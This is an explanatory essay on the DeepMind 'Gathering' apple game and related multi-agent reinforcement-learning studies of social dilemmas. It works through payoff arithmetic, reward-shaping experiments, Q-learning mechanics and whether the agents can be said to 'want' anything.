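# Aggression in multi-agent games: what the agent wants and what its programmers specified

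## The fruit-gathering experiment and the question it raises

Gathering is a computer game in which two software players collect apples and can fire on each other to knock the other out of play for a while. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, built it to study social dilemmas, situations in which each party can gain by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, reported that players fired on each other more if they had learned the game where apples were scarce than where apples were plentiful.

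People outside the field described this result in two ways. Some news reports, such as HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants*, presented a machine that has desires and is ready to attack to satisfy them. Critics such as Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, replied that machines learn only what people teach them. The argument came back in 2026 with stories like Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, this time about programs that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The apple game is a good place to start because its rules fit in a few lines.

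### The game and its vocabulary

The map is a flat grid. Apples appear on it as green pixels, and a player scores 1 point for collecting one. The apple then vanishes and grows back after a delay that the researchers can set. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other player from the game for a fixed time, which the researchers can also set. The researchers call this tagging, and it doesn't change either player's score. Leibo and colleagues wrote that competition over the apples was "the only potential motivation" for it.

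The players are agents, which in this field means programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it. The word alone does not imply a mind. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, describes agents simply as entities that perceive and act. A Gathering agent perceives a coloured picture of the part of the map in front of it, 15 squares ahead and 10 from side to side. It appears blue in this picture, and its opponent appears red. At each time step it takes one of the eight actions in its action set: a step in any of four directions, a turn to the left or right, a shot of the beam, or standing still. It therefore cannot shoot and walk towards an apple in the same time step.

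A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. In Gathering, the policy is a small neural network, a set of adjustable numbers used to calculate a score for each of the eight actions from the picture. These numbers are learned through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, rather than set by hand. The agent acts, and actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Reward is the number that the designers' code gives the agent after each step, 1 for an apple and otherwise 0. ACM notes that the field borrowed the term from psychology and neuroscience. The code contains only a number, though the word "reward" suggests something that the recipient enjoys.

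Training proceeds in episodes. An episode is one run of the game from a fresh start to the end, and in Gathering it lasts 1,000 steps. Within it the learning procedure looks further than the next step. It favours actions according to a total of the rewards still to come, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long technical survey of the field, calls the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

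Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues set it at 0.99 by default. At that value, an apple collected now adds 1 to the total, an apple 50 steps away adds about 0.6, and an apple 100 steps away adds about 0.37. Firing a shot never brings an immediate reward, so it can raise the total only through later rewards. If γ were 0, only the present step would count, and shooting would never be worthwhile.

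Murphy writes that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. This is standard language in the field, but it is easy to misread. It describes the mathematical problem that the designers set, and leaves open whether the trained program has a goal in the sense that a hungry animal has one.

### What the researchers counted as aggression

To compare agents' aggressiveness, Leibo and colleagues divided the number of times an agent fired its beam by the amount of time in which both agents were in the game. Leaving out the rest of the time makes sense because an agent has nobody to shoot at when its rival is off the map. If an agent fires 60 times in an episode of 1,000 steps, and one player or the other is out for 400 of those steps, its aggressiveness is 60 divided by 600, or 0.1 shots per step.

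The measure counts every shot, whatever the reason for it and whether or not it hits. Some shots in training were random. To make the agents try things out, the researchers had them pick actions at random, at every step in the beginning and at one step in ten by the end. One random action in eight is a shot, so at that final rate an agent whose network never ranked firing highest would still fire about once in 80 steps.

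Leibo and colleagues call the beam-use rate a proxy for the tendency to defect, which in game theory means taking the selfish option. They also describe an aggressive policy as one that makes frequent *attempts* to tag the rival, but the rate counts beam actions, and a player can fire the beam without trying to tag anyone. A smaller uncertainty is whether the count includes shots fired while the rival is out of the game, which their description does not make clear. If it does, the figures would be too high wherever players spend a lot of time out of the game, because those shots would increase the numerator while the denominator shrank.

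Later in 2017, much the same group tried measuring the beam's effect. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues defined "peace" as the average number of agents in play, not tagged out, at any moment. An agent that fires constantly but always misses would count as very aggressive in Gathering without reducing peace at all. A very accurate agent could reduce peace considerably while firing at a modest rate. Neither measure contains information about why an agent fires.

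### What happened when apples were scarce

The main experiment varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. The researchers trained separate agents under the different settings for 40 million steps each, or 40,000 episodes, and then compared their use of the beam.

Agents fired more where apples grew back slowly and where a tagged player stayed out for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted, and later changes in how often an agent fired were nearly always increases. Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out the "conflict-cost". The cost falls on the tagged player, and a longer time-out gives the agent that fired more steps alone with the apples. The term can therefore confuse readers who expect a higher cost to discourage fighting.

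The experiment compared agents that learned with plentiful apples to different agents that learned with scarce ones. It did not show a peaceful agent turning on its neighbour once the apples ran low. HuffPost UK, however, described a single pair that played fair while there were enough apples and turned aggressive when the supply fell. In DeepMind's own announcement, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) suggested the same story by writing that "as the number of apples is reduced" the agents learn that tagging may serve them better.

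Something closer to that story happened in the game that Perolat and colleagues built. Tagging again brought no direct reward or punishment, but apples grew back faster when more of them remained nearby, and a patch that the agents stripped bare stayed bare until the episode ended. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents found no benefit in tagging and learned not to do it. They then learned to harvest so quickly that they wiped out the apples in every episode. After about 1,500 episodes, when apples were very scarce, they began tagging each other, and they later did so where apples were less scarce too. The same agents went from peace to conflict, but the change took hundreds of episodes of further training, and no agent made it by weighing up a shortage in the middle of a game.

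Researchers still use Gathering, and newer work shows that aggression in the game depends on more than scarcity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) instructed language models to write the agents' policies as code and to maximise reward. Models that received only the resulting score wrote elaborate combat routines, while models that also received measures such as equality and peace divided the map into territories with "zero aggression".

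### Two readings of the same shots

On one reading, the agent attacks because it wants the apples. The researchers' wording suggests this. They use the terms greed, fear and temptation in their paper, although they define greed and fear as inequalities between payoffs, and in their announcement they describe agents that learn to carry out their "desired behaviour". There is also an argument for this reading. Tagging earns nothing, so the shots need another explanation, and the apples provide a good one, because agents learn to shoot in the conditions where removing a rival leaves them with more apples. That makes shooting an instrumental action, one that serves a further result and is not pursued for itself. If farmers in a dry valley fenced off their orchards and farmers in a wet valley did not, an observer would naturally say that the farmers in the dry valley wanted to keep their fruit.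 A defender of this reading sees no reason not to say the same of the agent.

On the other reading, the agent carries out what its programmers specified. People at DeepMind decided that an apple is worth a point, that there is a beam, and that two hits put a rival out of the game. They also set how fast apples grow back and picked the learning procedure that turns scores into behaviour. If they had left the beam out of the action set, there would have been no aggression to report. Loukides concluded that we learn nothing from the experiment. On this view, the reward, the rules and the algorithm fully explain the behaviour, so there is no need to say that the agent wants anything. Saying so may also mislead by drawing attention away from the people who made those choices.

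Each reading goes beyond the facts in one respect. The programmers made shooting possible and apples valuable, but they wrote no instruction to shoot when apples are scarce. Leibo and colleagues set out to test whether conflict would emerge under scarcity, which suggests they had not already specified it. Saying that they specified the aggression therefore means using "specified" for both what they wrote down and what followed from it in training, which are different things.

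Saying that these agents wanted something can easily imply more than they were capable of. Leibo explained in New Equipment Digest's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) that they had no short-term memory and so could not infer the other agent's intent. Such an agent chooses each action from the picture in front of it. It keeps no record of being hit, so it cannot hold a grudge, and it cannot fire out of an expectation of treachery. Leibo and colleagues add that their model addresses only the part of cooperative behaviour that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation. These limits count heavily against spite or revenge as an explanation of the shots, but less clearly against a desire for apples, which might require neither memory nor a view of anyone else's mind.

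### Questions inside the dispute

The quarrel over the word "wants" runs together several questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

The designers specified the rules and the reward function, and there is little room for disagreement about what these contain. It takes more work to see which rules make shooting advantageous and how much of the result was already settled before any agent acted.

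The agents were rewarded for gathering apples, but more than one description of what they learned may fit the trained network's behavior. The opponent always appears red, so "fire when something red is in line" and "remove the rival to get more apples" could produce nearly the same shots during training but lead to different behavior in a new situation.

More data about Gathering will not help settle whether its agents want anything until it is clear what wanting requires. Some philosophical accounts of desire require only the right pattern of behaviour. Others require inner states that play a particular role, or some capacity to feel. A small network that collects apples could meet one of these standards and fail another, and two people who agree on every fact about the experiment could still disagree about whether the network wants anything. The two readings may also be compatible, if an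 agent can want something *because* its programmers set things up so that it would.

Counting shots cannot show why an agent fires, because every shot counts the same whatever produced it. Trials that separate the possible explanations would be more telling. For example, researchers could put a trained agent on a map with no apples, or give it a rival that the beam no longer removes, and watch whether it keeps firing. Leibo and colleagues report no such trial. They wanted to know how scarcity affects cooperation among learning agents, and the rate of fire was enough for that purpose.

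## What the programmers specified, and when attacking pays

Gathering's designers fixed the reward, the eight actions, how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a tagged player stays out of the game. Other researchers have chosen their own values for the two delays, and in Gallego's version both last 25 steps.

Together, these settings determine how many apples an agent gains or loses by attacking, though none of them includes an instruction to attack or a reward for the rival's absence. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of when the gain exceeds the loss.

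### When tagging pays

Suppose that apples become available at a rate of s per step. One player can collect at most c per step, because it has to walk from apple to apple. If two equally good players leave each other alone, each collects s/2 per step, or c if s/2 is more than it can manage. That amount is min(s/2, c), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. A player that removes its rival for N steps collects min(s, c) per step during that time. To get there it must spend k steps aiming, and it collects nothing while it does so. Tagging pays when

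N × [min(s, c) − min(s/2, c)] > k × min(s/2, c)

The left side is the number of extra apples that the attacker collects while it is alone, and the right side is the number it gives up by aiming. This is only an illustration. It ignores discounting, and it ignores retaliation by the rival. Here are some results for c = 0.2, or one apple every five steps, and k = 10:

| Apples per step (s) | Steps the rival is out (N) | Extra apples | Apples given up | Does tagging pay? |
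|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any number | 0 | 2 | never |
| 0.3 | 25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | no |
| 0.3 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 0.1 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | yes |

At s = 0.5, both players are already collecting as fast as they can, so removing the rival only leaves apples that the attacker has no time to pick up. Leibo and colleagues found that agents did not learn to attack when apples were most abundant, and they give the same explanation, that the apples grew back faster than an agent could collect them.

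At s = 0.3, an attack breaks even when the time-out is 30 steps. When s is at most c, the condition reduces to N > k, so an attack is worthwhile if the rival stays away for longer than the aiming took. Slower apple regrowth and longer time-outs both favour attacking, and agents fired more under each in the experiment. This shows that the rules could make firing worthwhile before any agent had been trained, although it does not prove why any particular network learned to fire.

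The incentive to attack is strongest when there are just enough apples to keep one player busy, so greater scarcity does not always encourage aggression. With N = 25, an attack brings a net gain of 1.5 apples at s = 0.2, 0.75 at s = 0.1, and 0.15 at s = 0.02, when the map is nearly bare.

Discounting can turn an attack's net gain into a net loss, because the agent loses apples while aiming and gains the extra ones later. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the attack at s = 0.3 and N = 50 gains about 1.8 discounted apples and loses about 1.4, so it is still worthwhile. With γ at 0.9, it gains about 0.2 and loses about 1.0. Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with a higher discount factor took up tagging more readily, which is consistent with this result. The designers choose γ too, and that choice can determine whether aggression is worthwhile.

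The attacker's gain can be much smaller than the harm it does. Without discounting, with s = 0.3 and N = 50, the attacker has a net gain of one apple, while the rival misses 50 steps at 0.15 apples each, or 7.5 apples. If each player attacks whenever doing so would increase its own total, both may end up with fewer apples than if neither had attacked.

### Greed and fear as inequalities

Retaliation is harder to add to the formula, because it depends on what the rival has learned. Leibo and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the results of actual play. They treated policies that had learned with plentiful apples and short time-outs as cooperators, and policies that had learned with scarce apples and long time-outs as defectors. They then drew policies from the two groups, matched them for an episode and recorded the rewards, repeating this until the averages settled. The result is an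 empirical payoff matrix, a table of what each kind of policy earns against each kind of opponent. It has four entries, with names from game theory:

- R, the reward, is what each player earns when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is what each earns when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a cooperator who meets a defector.
- T, the temptation, goes to a defector who meets a cooperator.

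The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if at least one of two further inequalities holds. The condition 2R > T + S means that two players do better by cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other. The further inequalities are T > R, which the researchers call greed, and P > S, which they call fear. Three textbook games show how greed and fear can come apart:

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
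|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

The researchers estimated a payoff matrix for each combination of apple delay and time-out. Most of the combinations that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. T was above R because a player that removes a peaceful rival has all the apples to itself. P was above S because two aggressive players tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player with an aggressive rival never does. In these games the aggressive policy earns more against either kind of opponent.

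"Greed" and "fear" are therefore comparisons between average numbers of apples. The researchers calculate these averages after training, and the agents never receive the payoff table as input. An agent in Gathering chooses among steps, turns and shots, not between cooperating and defecting. Two programs that picked moves at random, with different probabilities, would also produce a payoff matrix, and it might well satisfy T > R. Leibo and colleagues note that their agents have no internal variables that directly correspond to psychological factors such as trust or emotion.

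The inequalities also don't depend on how much is at stake. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, prove that multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves their order unchanged. A Prisoner's Dilemma over a thousand apples therefore has the same "greed" as one over a single apple. The inequalities can still explain why training that favours higher rewards might favour an aggressive policy.

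### Experiments that changed the reward

If payoffs shape what agents learn, a different reward or a different beam should lead to different behaviour. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues changed both in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). They trained groups of five agents in two games. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more remain. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. The beam in these games takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, instead of imposing a time-out.

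A fine doesn't take the rival away from the apples, so a selfish agent has little reason to impose one. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) used the same fines in similar games. Its selfish agents fired the beam so often early in training that their scores were negative, and then learned to stop. They were rewarded only for what they earned, as in Gathering, but here a hit carried a one-point penalty and removed nobody.

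Hughes and colleagues then gave agents a reward that depended on how the others were doing. They borrowed a formula from economics:

u = r − [α/(n − 1)] × Σ max(rⱼ − r, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] × Σ max(r − rⱼ, 0)

Here u is the reward used in training, r is what the agent has earned, rⱼ is what another player has earned, and n is the number of players. The sums run over all the other players, and in the experiments the earnings were running totals in which older rewards gradually faded. The α term, which the researchers loosely call envy, subtracts points when others are ahead. The β term, which they loosely call guilt, subtracts points when the agent is ahead. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those values, an agent with 1 point receives a reward of −4 if four other players have 2 points each, and an agent with 2 points receives 1.95 if four other players have 1 point each.

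Each term helped mainly in one game. In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group felt "guilt", two of them came to clear waste regularly, and the group's total score was high. "Envy" brought no such improvement. In Harvest, "guilt" helped only slightly, but a single "envious" agent among five kept the apples from running out by fining players who took too many. The group lost much of its score to these fines.

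A smaller test shows the effect of the envy term more clearly. Two players were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The player with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other's remaining apples, but gained none by doing so. Agents with the ordinary reward did not press the button, but "envious" agents did. Unlike in Gathering, the designers had included the gap between the players in the envious agents' reward, so a rival's loss directly raised their own reward.

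Altmann and colleagues apply this formula to a Prisoner's Dilemma. R and P stay the same, T falls to T − β(T − S), and S falls to S − α(T − S). With the payoffs in the table above, α = 5 and β = 0.05, T drops from 4 to 3.8, which is still above R, so greed remains. S drops from 0 to −20, which increases fear. Envy in Harvest therefore probably worked through the fines, which deterred overharvesting, and not by making exploitation itself unattractive.

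McKee and colleagues tried a different formula, based on what psychologists call social value orientation, a person's preference about how rewards are divided between self and others. They expressed the division as an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others get everything. Each agent had a target angle and lost points in proportion to its distance from the target:

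U = r − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The weight w sets how much the division matters compared with the agent's own apples. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. For each game they trained 12 populations where every agent had the same target and 80 where targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's score at the end of training and an equality score, which is 0 if one agent receives everything and 1 if all receive the same amount. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches.

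| Population | HarvestPatch score | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup score | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of altruists earned far more than the selfish ones, but in HarvestPatch they shared their earnings much less equally, which the researchers had not expected. This may be because the formula gives every altruist the target of receiving less than the others, and they cannot all succeed. Most of the agents supported the group while a few specialised in collecting the apples. Populations with mixed targets avoided much of this problem.

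*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later extended these tests by training agents with the same angle formula in nine games. In its version of Clean Up, the group's score rose from 0.02 at 0° to 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°. In an open version of Harvest, the score was 80 at 0°, 68 at 45° and 255 at 90°, so agents with moderate concern for others did slightly worse than agents with none.

Guo and colleagues also tried adding a share of the other players' rewards to each agent's own. In Clean Up, the group scored zero without sharing and 1,780 when an agent's reward counted another player's apple half as much as its own. The score fell to 970 when all apples counted equally. They suggest that full sharing makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, and lets it get rewards from other agents' work without doing any itself.

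A reward that takes others into account does not necessarily reduce firing. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), researchers gave agents in Harvest preferences tied to their neighbours in a social network. In all but one of the network shapes, most of the best-connected agents fired more than the others and collected the fewest apples.

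### Tagging as a way of keeping others out

In the break-even formula, the players' actions don't affect the supply of apples. But in the game that Perolat and colleagues built, thinned-out patches regrow slowly, so the supply depends on how many players are harvesting. Tagging a rival removes it from the game for 25 steps, which leaves more apples for the attacker and gives the patch time to recover.

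Before tagging spread, the harvest fell to less than half the number of apples per episode that the agents had collected while moving at random at the start of training. As they began to tag each other more, the harvest recovered and rose slightly above its original level. Tagging protected the apples, although the agents were not rewarded for protecting them, because it always kept some players in time-out and so left fewer picking at any moment. In runs without the tagging action, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

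The agents did not benefit equally. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It kept the others out of part of the map, harvested there without exhausting the apples, and collected more than they did. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining area of apples. The researchers then let every agent tag and varied the walls on the map. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was also richer than the rest, the others never caught up. When regions had more entrances, or the map had no walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage.

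Perolat and colleagues also compared the payoffs of agents that could tag with those of agents that could not. After 3,000 episodes of training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger regardless of how many of the other players were taggers. If each player could choose, all of them would choose to be taggers, which is a Nash equilibrium because none would gain by switching alone. But the group as a whole earned the most when seven players were non-taggers and the rest were taggers, and it did badly when everyone was a tagger.

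### How much the designers could foresee

Designers largely control the incentive to attack. If they make the beam impose a fine instead of a time-out, selfish agents stop using it. If they also subtract points for falling behind, some agents start using it again. But designers can choose an incentive without knowing what behaviour it will reward.

The conflict in Gathering was fairly easy to predict, and the game's designers suspected in advance that scarcity would cause it. REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a blog post from a research project on responsible AI at Utrecht University, went further, calling the results "fairly obvious" from the games themselves and concluding that the system merely "optimises a function". But the post reverses one of the main results. It reports that more complex strategies led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, a second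 game in which two players hunt together, whereas Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The mistake does not refute the point about optimising a function, but it suggests that the behaviour was harder to predict from the rules than the post implied.

Other results were less planned. Perolat and colleagues' agents saved the apples by keeping some players out of the game, a strategy the researchers stress they did not build in. Altmann and colleagues changed the scale of the rewards during training, which left greed and fear intact. An existing method in which agents give each other fixed bonuses for cooperating then failed in most of the tests, and in some it did worse than no bonuses. Some designers now leave part of the reward for the agents to work out. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed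 and Jose (2026) have each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to judge how well the others are doing. In one version, that judgement feeds into the reward the agent learns from.

Designers can even be wrong about whether they have built a social dilemma. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured the largest share of its own reward an agent can keep, with the rest going to the other players, before selfish behaviour takes over. The limit was about 29 per cent in a seven-player harvest game and about 25 per cent in a cleaning game. In a third game, about mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help.

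Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms rather than red ones in the mushroom game serves both the common good and a purely selfish player. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the player that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split among all five players. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a player that eats green ones profits later when others eat the new ones. The researchers write that the selfish advantage of green was not immediately apparent from the game's design. When all five agents learned together from the start, they ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned less than they could have. They learned the value of the green ones only when the researchers began with a single player and added the others one at a time.

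## How training produces an agent that attacks

Gathering's rules can make an attack worthwhile, but an untrained agent has no information about them. Its network starts with arbitrary numbers, and it picks every move at random. A training method called Q-learning turns it into an agent that fires at its rival. Leibo and colleagues used a version that DeepMind had first built for video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks on seven Atari games from little more than the screen image and the changes in the score.

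### Eight estimates and a correction

The network calculates eight scores from a picture, one for each action. The score Q(s, a) estimates the discounted total of rewards that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest score unless it is making a random move.

The estimates are worthless at first. But each step supplies something to check them against, namely the reward it brought and the situation it led to. The learning procedure uses these to correct the estimate for the action that the agent took:

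Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest of the eight estimates for that situation. γ is the discount factor, 0.99 by default. η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that scales each correction.

The correction moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). Only r comes from the game. The rest is the network's own estimate of the rewards still to come from the new situation, so the procedure can learn from a single step without waiting for the episode to end. Value therefore spreads backwards, first to the step onto an apple, then to the step before it, and so on. Because a single network produces all the estimates, a correction for one picture also shifts the estimates for similar pictures.

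### How an unrewarded shot gains value

Suppose the rival has already been hit once and stands in the line of fire, and an apple lies one step away. Suppose the network assigns the next situation a value of 5 if the rival is still there and 6.5 if it is gone. The first row of the table gives the targets for firing and for taking the apple. The second row gives them for a map with so many apples that the next situation is worth 20 with or without the rival.

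| Apples | Target for the decisive shot | Target for taking the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 0 + 0.99 × 6.5 = 6.44 | 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 |
| Plentiful | 0 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 | 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8 |

Firing is better than taking the apple when apples are scarce, but not when they are plentiful. The decisive shot is the better choice whenever removing the rival adds more than 1/0.99, or about 1.01, to the value of the future, which is roughly the one apple the agent gives up by firing. These figures assume that the rival will have moved out of line if the agent goes for the apple. If the rival stood still, the agent would do better to take the apple first and then shoot, which would be worth 1 + 0.99 × 6.44 = 7.37.

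The agent's estimates reach these values through repeated corrections. If the estimate for the shot starts at 5 and η is 0.1, the first decisive hit raises it to 5 + 0.1 × (6.44 − 5) = 5.14. The eleventh such correction raises it above the apple's 5.95, and the agent then prefers to fire in that situation. The moves that lead up to the shot also gain value. The first of the two hits is worth 0.99 × 6.44 = 6.37 if the rival stays in line, and turning to face the rival is worth slightly less. With these numbers, a sequence of up to eight steps of turning and firing is still worth more than the apple. Real estimates are rougher, because shots miss and the same picture can lead to different outcomes.

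The same calculation applies to actions other than attacks. Like an attack, a step towards a distant apple earns no reward itself, but it has value because it leads to the apple.

### Random moves and stored experience

An agent's first shots are accidents, because every agent makes random moves in training. Random shots make up 12.5 per cent of its steps at the beginning and still make up 1.25 per cent at the end.

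Because of these stray shots, the agent keeps updating its estimate of the reward from firing. Perolat and colleagues used the same learning method and exploration schedule, which probably explains how their agents could return to tagging hundreds of episodes after they had learned to avoid it. While apples were plentiful, removing a rival added little to the shooter's future reward. Once the agents had learned to strip the map of apples, an accidental hit left the shooter with apples the rival would otherwise have taken, so the estimate for firing could rise.

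An agent also learns from earlier steps. It stores recent steps, each with its situation, action, reward and next situation, and the learning procedure samples from them at random. Mnih and colleagues point out that one step can then contribute to many corrections, so the agent can learn repeatedly from a single lucky hit. Random sampling also breaks up runs of nearly identical steps. Without it, an agent that currently favours moving left would learn mostly from what it finds on the left, and could reinforce its own errors.

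By default, each store in Gathering held 100,000 steps, or the last 100 episodes. New steps replace old ones, so the estimates can follow a rival whose behaviour is also changing.

### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the learner while keeping the game's rules the same. A higher discount factor made agents fire more, probably because the benefit of a hit arrives late. Agents that stored one million steps of experience instead of 100,000 fired less. The researchers attribute this to the agent having more experience of its rival's behaviour, which they say helps it dodge more than it helps it aim. That is plausible, but they report no separate measure of dodging.

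In their announcement, Leibo and colleagues report that agents with a larger network tagged more at every level of scarcity. The standard network is tiny compared with those in modern AI. It has two hidden layers of 32 units each, or about 34,000 adjustable numbers if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The researchers attribute the extra tagging to the difficulty of aiming. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack it must track the rival's position and line up its shots. A small network may fail to learn this even when attacking would increase the agent's reward.

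### Wolfpack

In the researchers' second game, Wolfpack, cooperating takes more skill than acting alone. Two players, the wolves, chase a third, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward reflects the idea that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one.

A wolf defects in this game by hunting alone, without attacking the other wolf. Leibo and colleagues measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. The result is 0 if both wolves are always present and 1 if the catcher is always alone.

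The wolf agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the capture radius was wider. The effect of the radius is partly geometric, since a wider circle will include the second wolf more often even if both wolves move the same way. The effect of the bonus is better evidence that the agents changed their behaviour. They learned two ways of hunting together. In one, the wolves found each other first and then went after the prey as a pair. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it.

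Agents with larger networks hunted alone less often in Wolfpack. A lone hunter only has to follow the prey, whereas wolves hunting together must also account for each other's positions. Agents therefore used the extra capacity to shoot more in Gathering but to cooperate more in Wolfpack, which counts against the link between intelligence and aggression that some headlines drew from Gathering alone.

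Leibo and colleagues use this reversal to argue that a payoff table leaves out an important factor, which is how hard it is to learn each policy. Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, although some settings of Wolfpack produce Chicken or Stag Hunt instead. In a payoff table, cooperating and defecting are equally easy to carry out. But an agent in training has to learn how to do each one while it learns which brings more reward, and it may settle on the policy that is easier to learn.

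The only evidence for this explanation is a comparison of two network sizes in two games. A stronger test would directly vary how hard it is to aim. If difficulty aiming holds small networks back, widening the beam or requiring only one hit should narrow the gap between them and large networks.

Each of the other two changes to the learner shifted behavior in the same direction in both games. Agents with a larger store hunted alone less, which the researchers attribute to having more opportunity to learn to coordinate. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards hunted alone more, and the researchers don't explain why. Their explanation for Gathering, that defection brings a reward only after a delay, does not obviously apply to a wolf that catches its prey alone.

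### What the agent lacks

Each agent in these games learns independently and treats the other as part of the environment. When a rival learns to shoot, the agent adapts as it would to any other change in the environment, such as apples growing back more slowly. Leibo and colleagues note that their agents "do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning". An agent may learn to turn away when something red faces it, but it has no model of what the other player knows or intends.

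The agent also cannot be shooting because it is losing or stressed. Its inputs do not include the players' scores, and it has no memory, so stress cannot build up as the apples run out.

The agent also does not plan when it acts. The 6.5 in the worked example summarises what happened after similar situations in training, and the agent does not get it by simulating the next 25 steps.

Perolat and colleagues note similar gaps in their own agents. People who share a fishery or a pasture can bargain, try to build consensus, reason about what others are thinking and appeal to officials. The agents can do none of this, yet the harvest in the game recovered, so the researchers suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough. They add that other animals also manage shared resources.

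Some newer agents do have a model of the other player. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes one for social dilemmas of the same kind as Gathering. But predicting what others will do is different from caring how they fare. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated the two in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents predict the partner's next move and then score each action as

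(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

where λ (lambda) runs from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure concern for the partner. The payoffs were R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. If the partner is sure to cooperate, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5 × (1 − λ), so cooperation wins in a single round once λ is above 0.4.

In the experiments, agents with λ at 0 mostly defected, regardless of how they predicted their partner's moves. Planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation when an agent's model of its partner predicted little reciprocity, but greatly increased cooperation with a partner that copied the agent's previous move. These results suggest that giving Gathering's agents foresight or a model of the rival would not, on its own, determine whether they fired more or less.

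### Habit and planning

Leibo and colleagues limit their model to habitual behaviour because Q-learning belongs to a family of methods that many researchers regard as the leading theory of how animals learn habits. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, review the experiments behind the distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. They call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome at the time.

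Devaluation is the standard test of whether an animal is acting for a goal or out of habit. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food unpalatable, and then lets the rat press the lever again without delivering any food. The rat presses less if it was pressing to get the food, but carries on if it was pressing out of habit, because past rewards reinforced the action and the food's present value doesn't affect it.

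If the designers of a Gathering agent made apples worthless after training and switched off further learning, the agent would go on collecting them and firing at its rival as before, because the reward is not an input to its network. The reward affects the agent only during training, when it is used to adjust the network.

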